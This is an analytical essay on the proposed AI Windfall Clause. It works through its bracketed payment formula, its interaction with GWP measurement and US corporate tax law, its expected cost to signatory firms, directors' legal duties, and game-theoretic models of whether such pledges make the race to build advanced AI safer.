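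A firm with profits of 10% of GWP and a 20% profit margin would have revenue equal to half of GWP. In discussing the highest bracket, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such a firm would receive at least half of all revenue in the world. Its share would be smaller, though still extraordinary, because the combined revenue of all firms is much larger than GWP. The price of steel, for example, counts once in the steelmaker's sales and again in the carmaker's.

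The formula still works despite this mismatch, because a contract can use the ratio of any two published numbers the parties agree on. The mismatch matters when someone defends the 1% threshold as a measure of a firm's share of the world's income. Subtracting investment gains from profit would strengthen that defense, but it would also give the parties another item to dispute.

The firm's own output is also part of the denominator. This makes little difference near the windfall threshold, since every extra dollar the firm adds to GWP raises the threshold by only one cent. The firm's effect on other businesses can matter more. For example, two firms might each earn $1.2 trillion in profit. One takes its business from rivals and leaves GWP at $118.35 trillion, so its profit is 1.01% of GWP and it owes about $14 billion. The other sells tools that help the rest of the economy produce an additional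 $10 trillion, so its profit is only 0.93% of GWP and it owes about $10.7 billion. A firm that makes others richer therefore owes slightly less, which suits a clause aimed at concentrated wealth.

Automation can raise profits as a share of gross world product (GWP) even if GWP doesn't grow. If employers replaced $1 trillion of wages with AI that cost almost nothing to run, and prices and output stayed the same, profits would rise by about $1 trillion and GWP would not change. But those profits might be spread over thousands of employers, none of which would come near the threshold.

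### When AI makes things cheap or free

Statisticians value most output at the price buyers pay. If AI does for $5 what a translator used to do for $50, the same translation adds less to GWP. The total recovers if customers spend the $45 they save on something else. Otherwise, GWP measured in dollars falls even though people have no less than before. A free chatbot answer brings in no sales, however useful it is.

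The formula compares this year's profit with this year's GWP, and both have to be in current dollars, so it can't adjust for falling prices by using real GDP, which tracks quantities, as economists often do. Suppose free AI services eliminated $20 trillion of paid work and nobody spent the savings elsewhere. GWP would drop from about $118 trillion to about $98 trillion, and the windfall threshold would fall from $1.18 trillion to $980 billion. A chip maker with a steady profit of $1.1 trillion would then be above the threshold, and its payment would rise from about $10 billion to about $32 billion.

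The lower threshold is less of a mistake than it first appears for a clause about concentrated wealth. The chip maker could fairly complain that the threshold fell as if the world had become poorer, when it had become richer. But its owners would hold a larger share of the money that people still earn and spend, and each of their dollars would buy more. The mistake would be more serious if the parties had meant 1% of GWP to represent a fixed level of human prosperity.

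The physical side of the AI boom is much easier to find in the statistics. The IMF's October 2026 outlook includes charts on growth in AI trade and on value-added spillovers from South Korean and Taiwanese technology exports. Taiwan, the main producer of advanced AI chips, grew by 8.7% in 2025, according to the IMF's April tables. GWP has an advantage over national figures here. The United States subtracts imports from its GDP, so a Taiwanese chip installed in Texas adds little to the American total. Globally, imports and exports cancel out, so the chip's full value is counted once.

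AI services are harder to count in GDP, partly because the accounting rules are old. Most countries broadly follow the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international manual for calculating GDP, and the IMF notes that a few use versions from before 1993. Countries take years to adopt a new edition. If statisticians find a way to include more of the value people get from free AI, GWP could jump in a revision, as Nigeria's GDP did, and every threshold would rise with it. Closing each year's accounts after a final correction would protect the payments already made. For later years, the contract would need a rule for adjusting the percentages when the definition of GDP changes.

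## How the brackets turn profit into a payment

O'Keefe and colleagues use a simple arithmetic rule, which they call the windfall function, to calculate the payment from the firm's profit and GWP. Their version has four brackets, with a 1% rate modelled on ordinary corporate giving and a 20% rate just below typical corporate tax rates. In the table, *p* is the firm's profit, and both *p* and the payment are percentages of GWP.

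| Profit *p* (% of GWP) | Marginal rate | Payment (% of GWP) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1) |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) |
| Above 10 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10) |

Each constant is the total the firm owes on the lower brackets. A firm that fills the 1% bracket owes 1% of 0.9, which is 0.009. Filling the 20% bracket adds 20% of 9, or 1.8, for a total of 1.809.

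The next table applies the formula to six profit levels, with dollar amounts based on the 2025 GWP of $118.35 trillion.

| Profit (% of GWP) | Payment (% of GWP) | Average rate | Profit in dollars | Payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.8% | $592 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% | $1.18 trillion | $10.7 billion |
| 2 | 0.209 | 10.5% | $2.37 trillion | $247 billion |
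| 5 | 0.809 | 16.2% | $5.92 trillion | $957 billion |
| 10 | 1.809 | 18.1% | $11.8 trillion | $2.14 trillion |
| 20 | 6.809 | 34.0% | $23.7 trillion | $8.06 trillion |

The steepest change comes just after the windfall threshold, where doubling profit from 1% to 2% of GWP increases the payment about 23-fold. The average rate then climbs slowly, because the lightly charged first 1% of GWP still counts in the firm's total profit. In the 20% bracket the average rate is 20% minus 19.1%/*p*, so it approaches 20% but never reaches it. Even a firm whose profit equalled the whole of GWP would owe 46.8% of it, not 50%.

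### The $5 trillion example, step by step

In the 2020 report's example, a firm makes a $5 trillion profit in a $268 trillion world economy. The bracket boundaries are $268 billion (0.1% of GWP), $2.68 trillion (1%) and $26.8 trillion (10%), so the firm's profit ends partway through the 20% bracket.

1. The first $268 billion of profit costs nothing.
2. The next $2.412 trillion, which takes the firm up to the windfall threshold, costs 1%, or $24.12 billion.
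3. The remaining $2.32 trillion costs 20%, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, an average rate of about 9.8%. Nearly all of it comes from the last step.

The paper gives the firm's profit as 1.8% of GWP, although $5 trillion divided by $268 trillion is closer to 1.87%. Its total is still right because the calculation uses dollars. But putting the rounded 1.8% into the formula would give a payment of about $453 billion, $35 billion too low. A real clause should therefore set the brackets in dollars each year, or forbid rounding until the last step.

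### Six criteria for a good schedule

O'Keefe and colleagues list six desirable features for a windfall function: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness. They think their schedule has all six, at least roughly, and that this suggests someone could design an acceptable windfall function.

The familiar tax-style brackets add transparency by making it easier for outsiders to check the payment. The authors also consider a marginal rate that rises smoothly with profit, but worry that it would be harder to follow.

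The definition of profit doesn't specify whether a signatory can subtract the windfall payment from its profit before calculating the payment. Companies normally record donations as an expense, which lowers the pre-tax income that counts as profit under the clause, so a signatory could argue that it should subtract the payment. In the 20% bracket this would cut the payment by a sixth, so the firm earning 2% of GWP would owe $206 billion instead of $247 billion. The worked examples in the report apply the rates to the full profit. A windfall clause needs a rule like the one in American tax law, which faces the same circularity. As The Tax Adviser's *Deducting corporate charitable contributions* explains, a corporation calculates its limit on deductible gifts from its taxable income before subtracting the gifts.

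The formula adjusts to the size of the world economy. If a firm's profit and GWP both double, the payment doubles and the average rate stays the same, whether the growth is real or just inflation.

**Adequacy** is harder to judge. O'Keefe and colleagues want payments large enough to significantly ease the problems that motivate the clause, while accepting that others will have to help. They note that $488 billion is more than Americans give to charity in a year, and about a tenth of the 2019 US federal budget. But the $247 billion owed at 2% of GWP would give eight billion people only about $31 each. The payment would reach $1,000 per person only at around 20% of GWP, a level O'Keefe and colleagues find difficult to imagine. The money could do far more if the distributor spent it on the poorest people or on low-cost health programmes, but one firm just past the threshold could not replace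 the wages of a large part of the world's workforce.

Whether the payments are adequate also depends on how many firms share the profits. A single firm earning 4.5% of GWP would owe about $839 billion. Five unrelated signatories earning 0.9% each would owe about $47 billion in total, although their combined profit would be the same and displaced workers would need just as much help.

**Pre-windfall commitment** means that the firm pays small sums before its profits become very large. These payments show that the firm intends to be bound and give the distributor a reason to set up its procedures early. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to negotiate those procedures more on their merits while little money is at stake. At the 2025 GWP, a firm can owe at most $10.7 billion a year in the 1% bracket, which is more than enough to test the procedures.

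The authors think profits are unlikely to jump quickly from the zero bracket to the 20% bracket, so a signatory would have time to practise. Profit has to grow tenfold relative to GWP to pass through the 1% bracket, which would take a little over three years if the firm's share doubled every year. That is not long to build an institution that can spend hundreds of billions of dollars well. A firm that went straight from losses to enormous profits might get no practice. The signatory and distributor could reduce this risk by agreeing on procedures when they sign.

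**Competitiveness** means that signing should not leave a firm at an excessive disadvantage to rivals that have not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that any firm regularly earning over 1% of GWP is already extremely competitive and could still invest huge sums. This argument works well for a single dominant firm but is less convincing when there are two of similar size and only one has signed. If each earned profits of 2% of GWP, the non-signer would have $247 billion more each year, before tax, to spend on computing power, research or lower prices. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that higher corporate taxes reduce investment, by an amount that economists still dispute, and they expect the clause to have a similar effect. The schedule probably meets this criterion least securely of the six.

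### Kinks and notches

The remaining criterion, **incentive alignment**, requires that a signatory always be better off earning more. Meeting it depends on how the payment changes at the edge of a bracket. Tax economists call a jump in the marginal rate a kink and a jump in the total owed a notch. The 2020 schedule has three kinks, at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of GWP, and no notches.

Careless drafting could create a notch, a sudden jump in the payment when profit crosses a threshold. Suppose a clause said that a firm earning between 0.1% and 1% of GWP owes 1% of its profit, and one earning between 1% and 10% owes 20%. These rates match the 2020 schedule, but each applies to all of the firm's profit instead of only the part inside the bracket. The table compares the two rules around the 2025 windfall threshold of $1,183.5 billion.

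| Profit | Owed under the 2020 schedule | Kept | Owed under the careless clause | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,180 billion | $10.6 billion | $1,169 billion | $11.8 billion | $1,168 billion |
| $1,190 billion | $12.0 billion | $1,178 billion | $238 billion | $952 billion |
| $1,300 billion | $34.0 billion | $1,266 billion | $260 billion | $1,040 billion |
| $1,470 billion | $68.0 billion | $1,402 billion | $294 billion | $1,176 billion |

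Under the careless clause, earning another $10 billion would leave the firm about $226 billion worse off. It would have to raise its profit to about $1.46 trillion before it kept as much as it did at the threshold. If the rate on all profit then rose to 50% at 10% of GWP, the firm's profit would have to reach 16% of GWP for it to break even. Its managers would have good reason to keep profit just below each threshold, perhaps by delaying sales or, in an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, by making unnecessary capital investments.

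Under the 2020 schedule, a signatory has no such motive to hold down its profit, because it always keeps part of each extra dollar: 100 cents in the lowest bracket, 99 in the second, 80 in the third and 50 in the highest. The payment also doesn't jump at the boundaries between brackets. If a firm's profit falls exactly on a boundary, both brackets' formulas give the same payment, so there is no need to argue about which one applies.

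A kink in the payment schedule still affects behaviour. Just below the windfall threshold, $1 billion of extra profit costs the firm $10 million, and just above it $200 million. A project that was barely worth doing at the lower rate may not be worth doing at the higher one, and a firm gains by moving profit from a year above the threshold to a year below it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the jump in marginal rates, but argue that a firm has no obvious moment to start evading the clause because the total payment rises without a break. The total does rise that way, but any finance department would notice that avoidance becomes 20 times more valuable at the threshold.

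A smoother schedule could spread that change out. For example, the marginal rate could rise in a straight line from 1% at the windfall threshold to 20% at 2% of GWP. A firm earning 2% of GWP would then owe 0.114% of GWP, a little over half of what it owes under the 2020 schedule. To collect the same amount, the designers would have to start the rise earlier or end it at a higher rate.

### Adding income tax

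A signatory also pays income tax, which the formula leaves out. O'Keefe and colleagues call the subject legally and economically complex, and say a final version may need to adjust for tax to avoid distorting firms' decisions. The combined burden of the tax and the windfall payment depends largely on how much of the payment the firm can deduct from its taxable income.

Suppose an American signatory's taxable income equals its accounting profit and it pays only the 21% federal tax. If it can deduct none of its payment to the distributor, the two rates add up to 41% in the 20% bracket and 71% in the top one. This could happen if the distributor is a foreign body, because the deduction covers gifts to American charities, governmental entities and certain other organisations. If the firm can deduct the whole payment, each dollar it pays the distributor reduces its tax by 21 cents. On an extra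 $100 of profit in the 20% bracket, it then pays $20 to the distributor and $16.80 in tax (21% of the remaining $80), a combined rate of 36.8%.

Until the end of 2025, the main limit was the 10% cap on deductible gifts. A windfall payment reaches 10% of profit when profit is about 1.91% of GWP. Past that point the combined marginal rate rises to 38.9%, rather than 41%, because the cap rises with income. An extra $100 of profit adds $20 to the payment and allows another $10 of deductions.

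For tax years beginning after 2025, Congress lets a corporation deduct only the part of its gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income. Quesenberry and Tucker (2025), two tax advisers at KPMG, point out in *Navigating the New 1 Percent Floor On Corporate Charitable Deductions* that the statute leaves the maximum deduction unclear. It might still be 10% of taxable income for a firm that gives at least 11%, or it might now be 9%. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation chose 9% in an explanation of the law released in May 2026. But according to KPMG's *JCT general explanation of “One Big Beautiful Bill” (“Bluebook”)* (2026), the staff conceded that the statute might need a technical correction to reflect that intent, and courts do not treat such explanations as official legislative history.

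The table gives the combined marginal rate in each range, using the 9% reading for the current rules.

| Profit (% of GWP) | No deduction | Current US rules | Payment fully deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| 1 to 1.91 | 41.0% | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| 1.91 to 10 | 41.0% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Above 10 | 71.0% | 69.1% | 60.5% |

A firm in the 1% bracket always owes slightly less than 1% of its profit, so the new floor prevents it from deducting the token payments unless its other gifts already exceed the floor. A windfall payment exceeds the floor by itself once profit passes about 1.005% of GWP. Between 1% and that point, the combined rate is 41%. The 10% reading would make little difference. The firm would reach its deduction ceiling at 2.12% of GWP instead of 1.91%, and its rate above that would be 38.9%.

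The firm whose $2.37 trillion profit equals 2% of GWP owes the distributor $247 billion. It can deduct $213 billion of this, which saves it about $45 billion in tax, so the US Treasury indirectly bears 18% of the payment. The firm's tax and windfall payment total about $700 billion, or 30% of its profit.

The firm still has an incentive to earn more after tax, because even at a combined rate of 71% it keeps 29 cents of each extra dollar. But tax weakens the authors' argument that a maximum rate of 50% leaves room to invest in innovation even at extremely high profits. Under current American rules, the firm would keep about 31 cents of each extra dollar in the top bracket, not 50.

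#### Carryovers, timing and old losses

A firm that gives more than the deduction limit can carry the excess forward for up to five years. This helps a signatory whose profit later drops below 1.91% of GWP, because it then has room to deduct the excess. If its profit stays above that level, the carryover expires unused.

The carryover rule also creates a notch in the tax law. A firm whose gifts stay within 10% of its taxable income permanently loses the deduction for the first 1%. If it gives even a dollar more than 10%, it can carry that 1% forward as well. In Quesenberry and Tucker's example, a corporation with $10 million of taxable income gives $1,000,001 instead of $1 million, which preserves a $100,000 deduction. For a signatory near 1.91% of GWP, the same rule could be worth up to $4.7 billion in later tax savings. A firm just below that level would benefit from adding a small voluntary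 gift if it expected to have room to use the carryover.

A corporation that uses accrual accounting can deduct a gift its board approved during the year if it pays by the original due date of its tax return, normally April 15 for a firm with a December year-end. The GWP figure may come out after that date, in which case the deduction would cover only the firm's provisional payment, and a later top-up would count towards the next year's limit.

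Past losses can shrink the deduction much further. American law lets a firm offset up to 80% of a year's taxable income with old losses, and the limit on deductible gifts depends on the income left. Quesenberry and Tucker's equations imply that a firm using the full 80% could deduct gifts worth only about 1.9% of its income before either deduction, instead of 9%. The firm's tax bill would also be much smaller, and few firms could have enough old losses to offset most of a trillion-dollar profit for long.

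#### Gift or business expense

A signatory could avoid the limits on gifts if its payments counted as ordinary business expenses, which are fully deductible. The new floor makes this more attractive for all corporate donors, as Bloomberg Government's *New Corporate Charitable Donation Rule Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes. But to qualify under the regulations, a payment must relate directly to the firm's business, and the firm must reasonably expect a financial return commensurate with the payment.

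Tax authorities have accepted this for a supermarket chain that set aside 1% of its sales for charity as a promotion, and for a stockbroker that advertised a donation of 6% of its commissions. They refused it for a newspaper that funded a reading programme for young children, because the benefit to the newspaper was too remote. A signatory could reuse the argument its directors would offer to shareholders, that signing was a fair exchange at the time. This argument might well work for the token payments, which resemble ordinary promotional giving. It is much less likely to work for a $247 billion payment, because the firm would have to show that it could expect a return of similar size.

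#### Relief from a double burden

In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could release firms from their obligations if tax and windfall payments together exceeded some reasonable threshold. The drafters would have to avoid bringing back a notch. If the clause stopped applying entirely once the combined burden passed 50% of profit, a firm under current American rules would reach that point when its profit was about 16.7% of GWP. It would then owe the distributor about $6.1 trillion, and one more dollar of profit would cancel the whole debt.

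A better rule would reduce the payment just enough to hold the combined burden at 50%. The firm would still gain from every extra dollar, and the total would not jump. But once the limit applied, any further tax increase would come out of the distributor's money and cost the firm nothing, so the firm would have little reason to oppose it and its home government would have a strong reason to pass it.

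## How the numbers were chosen and what they cost a signatory

O'Keefe and colleagues based two of their rates on what companies already pay in donations and taxes. A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, and they use that rate for profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product (GWP). The 20% rate is just below both the American corporate tax rate of 21% and the average corporate tax rate worldwide. They say little about the 50% rate. They find it hard to imagine a firm earning more than 10% of GWP, and they think such a firm would face so little competition that a high rate would not put it at much of a disadvantage.

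"The Windfall Clause" sets the windfall threshold at 1% of gross world product (GWP), above any profit found in the historical record. The other two boundaries, 0.1% and 10%, look like round numbers on either side of it. None of these figures comes from an estimate of what displaced workers would need. That is understandable, because the scheme is voluntary and the rates have to look tolerable to firms.

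The 1% rate applies only to profit above 0.1% of GWP, so it is milder than the comparison with ordinary giving suggests. A firm earning 0.2% of GWP would owe 0.5% of its profit, half of what a typical large company already gives. The authors think such early payments help to show an intention to be bound, and they cite *R.G. Group v. Horn & Hardart*, a 1984 federal appeals decision that applied New York law. They concede that asking for money this early may put some firms off signing.

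### Cheap to sign, unlikely to pay

The windfall threshold largely determines how much a firm gives up by signing. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of GWP instead of 1%, a signatory earning $200 billion would owe about $16 billion a year at the 2025 GWP of $118.35 trillion, compared with $0.8 billion under the 2020 schedule. The distributor would be far more likely to receive large sums, but the most profitable firms would foresee the cost and probably refuse to sign. With a high threshold, a board can agree at little expected cost, but the distributor may never receive anything. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that later versions will make payment "neither too likely nor too unlikely", but they don't name a target probability.

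A firm's willingness to sign should also fall as its prospects improve. In reply to the worry that signing would look like a boast about future riches, the proposal argues that if directors are doing their duty to shareholders, a signature suggests that the firm does *not* expect a windfall soon. This is a good answer, but it also means that a voluntary clause will tend to attract the firms least likely to owe anything.

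One suggested variation would let a firm with better odds of a windfall promise a smaller share of it. To keep the expected cost equal, a firm with a 10% chance of a windfall would promise a tenth of the share promised by a firm with a 1% chance. This might persuade the leading firms to sign, but the firm most likely to receive a windfall would then give away the smallest share.

### Recalculating the expected cost

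O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost of signing in their 2019 paper and repeated the estimate in the long report. They imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion a year in their worked example and a 99% chance of owing nothing. If the firm earns that much, it owes $488.12 billion a year in 2010 dollars, starting in 2060 and continuing forever. Because money due decades from now is less of a burden than money due today, they discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for an internet software firm.

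The formula multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting. The first payment is 41 years away, so it counts at 0.9^41, or about 1.3% of its face value. The discounted payments total $64.9 billion, and 1% of that is $649 million.

Discounting at 10% normally means dividing by 1.1 for each year, since a dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year. Multiplying by 0.9 instead is equivalent to discounting at 11.1%, which makes a large difference over four decades. Under the usual method, a perpetual payment of $488.12 billion a year is worth $4,881 billion in 2059, one year before it starts. Dividing that by 1.1^40 gives a 2019 value of about $108 billion. The expected cost is then $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

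Inflation makes a bigger difference. The payments are in 2010 dollars, which exclude inflation, but a company's cost of capital normally includes it. If inflation averages 2%, the 10% discount rate falls to about 7.8% after inflation, and the expected cost rises to about $3 billion. The estimate also assumes that payments last forever. If they lasted only a decade, the expected cost at the 10% rate would be about $660 million, because the first ten payments make up 61% of the total.

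*The Windfall Clause* compares its $649 million estimate with the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, that Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, more than any other company that year. It concludes that signing costs only 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy. With the corrected discounting, the expected cost is $1.08 billion, or 160% more. But this comparison overstates the clause's relative cost, because Gilead's figure covers one year and the clause's figure covers all future years. Spread evenly over those years at a 10% discount rate, $1.08 billion comes to about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave in 2015.

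The result depends far more on the chance and date of a windfall than on any of these corrections. The table varies those two assumptions and keeps the $488 billion payment and the 10% rate fixed.

| Years from signing to first payment | Present cost if the windfall is certain | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | $108 billion | $1.08 billion | $10.8 billion |
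| 20 | $798 billion | $8.0 billion | $80 billion |
| 10 | $2,070 billion | $20.7 billion | $207 billion |

A firm that saw a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years would face an expected cost about 320 times the published estimate. The world economy would be smaller that soon, so the payment might be closer to half as large. The expected cost would still be around $100 billion, which is too much for any board to treat as ordinary philanthropy.

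The authors also use steep discounting to answer the objection that the clause cannot be both cheap for firms and valuable to the public. They reply that some of the benefits, such as calmer politics, don't require a windfall. They add that shareholders discount distant costs heavily, while the public has less reason to discount distant harms such as an entrenched concentration of power. At a discount rate of 2% a year instead of 10%, the same promise has an expected value of about $110 billion, roughly a hundred times what it costs the shareholders.

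### How far the business judgment rule protects directors

The legal case for signing also rests mainly on the low expected cost. Under the business judgment rule, American courts defer to a decision if the directors had no personal interest in it, informed themselves reasonably, and rationally believed it was good for the company. The rule exists partly because a judge who knows how a gamble turned out may struggle to assess fairly whether it was sensible. Without this protection, directors would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

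O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2007 Delaware case about Tyson Foods, which had promised benefits to a consultant's wife if the consultant died. The court said the relevant figure was the cost of the risk when the company made the promise, not what it ended up paying. O'Keefe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the clause and to their comparison with Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook stock options, which technically had no value when granted because the exercise price equalled the value of the shares.

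The analogy supports judging a promise by its value at signing, but it is less useful for judging what the company gets in return. Options reward an executive for work that may raise the share price, while a distributor does no such work. The directors would have to rely on goodwill, easier hiring and lower political risk. The evidence cited on hiring is a study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A single pledge is unlikely to save a company nearly that much.

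The defense weakens as large profits become likelier. A board could justify an expected cost of $1 billion with fairly vague benefits, but it would need much better evidence to justify $100 billion. The authors accept that agreeing to a clause could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. Some of the benefits would also grow, since a government is most tempted to seize or heavily tax a firm that is about to become very rich, but it is hard to say whether they would grow as fast as the cost.

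The payment looks less extreme as a share of profit. In the $5 trillion example it is 9.8%, just within the 10% limit on tax-deductible gifts that Delaware courts have used as a guide, but above the 9% that applies on one reading of current law. The courts have also tolerated gifts that may have been larger. When shareholders of Occidental Petroleum challenged its spending on a museum for its chief executive's art collection, the parties disputed whether the gift was worth 7% of net income or as much as 17%, and the courts approved a settlement without deciding which was right. But that was a single gift, and a windfall clause could require a payment every year.

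*The Windfall Clause* argues that if a shareholder waited until the windfall to ask a court to stop the payments, the court would refuse. Even if paying breached the directors' duties, an order to stop would take away the contractual rights of an innocent distributor. In a 2012 case over the merger of two pipeline companies, El Paso and Kinder Morgan, a Delaware judge thought the shareholders would probably win on the merits but declined to rewrite the deal at Kinder Morgan's expense. But in the *Revlon* takeover case of 1986, the court did override a bidder's contractual rights, apparently because the bidder had helped to shut out a rival. A distributor that signed up a firm just before a windfall, knowing that the board was giving away a fortune, might look less innocent than one that had signed twenty years earlier.

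### A race for a shared prize

The reasons given so far for signing are mostly about reputation. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) propose that the clause could also make the competition to build advanced AI less dangerous for the firms themselves. They start from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each firm has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone.

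A firm's enmity towards its rivals, written *e*, is how much it minds losing to them. At 0, the firm considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and at 1, as bad as a disaster. When all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

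Under the clause, the winner must donate a pledged share of the prize, τ. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how much firms dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity, *e*. Every firm gets some satisfaction from the donations whoever wins, so losing is less painful. Effective enmity falls to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), and the leader can take more safety precautions. The table applies these formulas to the same race, with donation enmity of 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping the whole prize.

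| Pledged share | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9.8% | 57% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both firms gain from a large pledge, because part of a prize that survives is worth more than all of a prize that will probably be lost. Bova and colleagues find that firms have stronger reasons to join a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous. More competitors, more closely matched firms and greater enmity between them all make a clause attractive, even to firms that somewhat dislike the causes it would fund.

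The 9.8% row uses the average rate from the $5 trillion example, and a pledge at that rate hardly changes the danger. The result is similar when firms sign before anyone knows who will lead. In the model's standard case of two firms, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23%. A pledge of the whole prize eliminates that chance, and firms will make it if donation enmity is below about 0.4. A 9.8% pledge lowers the chance only to 21%. The model is therefore better evidence for a much more demanding clause than for the 2020 schedule.

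Bova and colleagues address free riding by making the clause binding only if every competitor signs. A firm then compares a race in which everyone has promised to share with one in which nobody has, which removes the temptation to stay out while others sign. However, a single holdout can keep the clause from ever taking effect. The 2020 clause binds each signatory separately, so a holdout cannot block it, but signatories have no guarantee that their rivals are bound too.

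They also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. They find that, on average, firms that know their positions are often more willing to accept a clause than firms that don't. A leader far enough ahead is an exception, because it can already be fully safe without giving anything away. Such leaders are common in the standard case. With donation enmity of 0.2, a leader bound to donate the whole prize would prefer no clause whenever its lead exceeded 0.4. The model's assumptions about capability imply that this happens in about 64% of races, so a court would still have to enforce the promise.

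Several assumptions matter here: there is one winner, firms choose their level of safety once, a disaster hurts every firm equally, and nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. If a firm could get very rich from AI that posed no such danger, the clause would cost it money without improving safety.

Two newer models also point to the prize as a main cause of racing. One is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), in which three competing labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months. A common rule on research effort would stretch that stage to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Removing the contest for the commercial prize first closes over 90% of that gap in risk. The contest explains less if the model first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, and its average share over the two orders is 65%.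 In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average is 44%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that a clause that took away most of the prize could slow the race considerably. Gan also finds that restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

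Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy an AI system. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect whether a rival does better by going first or waiting. A worse potential catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race, but giving the loser a large enough share of the prize does, and Tan names windfall clauses as a way to do this. The 2020 clause would have only a weak effect of this kind, because it pays the money to humanity at large. If the rivals were countries and the money were divided equally among all people, a losing country with a sixth of the world's population would receive under 2% of the winner's profit in the $5 trillion example.

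### Could the clause make racing worse?

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 essay on an effective altruism discussion site, argues that a clause could intensify the race if the founder chooses who receives the donations. A founder who owns 10% of a firm can normally spend about 10% of its profit freely. If the firm donates half its profit, the founder can spend 5% freely and direct another 50% to causes, possibly including political ones. Winning the race would then bring the founder more influence than it would without the clause. Rival chief executives might also fear this more than a win whose profits went to ordinary shareholders, which would at least benefit their own investments.

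One commenter replied that in the 2020 report's sketches, the money goes to a body outside the firm's control. The essay's author agreed that this was the intention, but said that no firm appeared to have set up such a body and that management would probably have a lot of influence over its makeup. Board supervision would help only a little, since many technology founders have boards full of friends or shares with extra votes.

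The disagreement is about how the winner and the losers view the donations. Bova and colleagues give both the same donation enmity. If instead the winner values donated money as much as money it keeps, and the losers resent both equally, the clause has no effect on safety. If the losers resent donated money more than money the winner keeps, safety falls. In the race described above, with half the prize pledged and losers' donation enmity at 0.7, the leader's safety drops from 40% to 33%. The essay's remedy is to fix the beneficiaries in advance, for example by paying everyone equally in cash. That seems right, and it makes the choice of distributor part of the safety case for the clause. A firm that signed first and chose the recipients later could leave its rivals more worried than before.

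The essay also warns that tax and the clause could together take more than 100% of a firm's profit, because the 2020 formula uses profit before tax. A firm earning 20% of GWP would owe the distributor 34% of its profit. If that donation were not tax-deductible, a tax above 66% would leave the firm with a loss. Basing the formula on after-tax profit would prevent this, but every tax increase would then reduce the donation.

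### Investors and innovation

Investors might prefer firms that haven't signed, since those firms can offer them a larger share of any windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues take this seriously because it would handicap the more public-spirited competitors. They suggest paying the distributor in shares instead of cash, and giving new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits. This works only if the preferred shares protect new investors from the clause's cost, but a firm could then keep issuing them until the distributor's claim was worth very little. If the new shares carry their part of the cost, investors still have a reason to prefer firms that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call for careful economic analysis and say that a clause that unavoidably created perverse incentives might not be worth pursuing.

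The clause could also discourage a signatory from investing. Suppose a firm needs a 10% return after tax and is considering a data center that would earn 15% before tax. With a 21% tax, the return is 11.9%, so the firm builds it. If the clause's 20% rate also applies and the payment isn't tax-deductible, the return falls to 8.9% and the firm doesn't build it. The authors reply that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect today's decisions much, and that a firm already earning them could still invest huge sums. The first point is persuasive for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but not for one about to cross the threshold. The second doesn't change the decision about the data center, because a firm with plenty of money still has no reason to build something that earns too little.

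Research is a partial exception because American accounting rules generally count research spending as a cost in the year it occurs. A signatory already in the 20% bracket would therefore owe 20 cents less for each dollar it spent on research, and 20 cents more for each dollar the research later earned. The clause would discourage research more at a firm still below the threshold, which would bear the full cost now and give up a fifth of the eventual profit.

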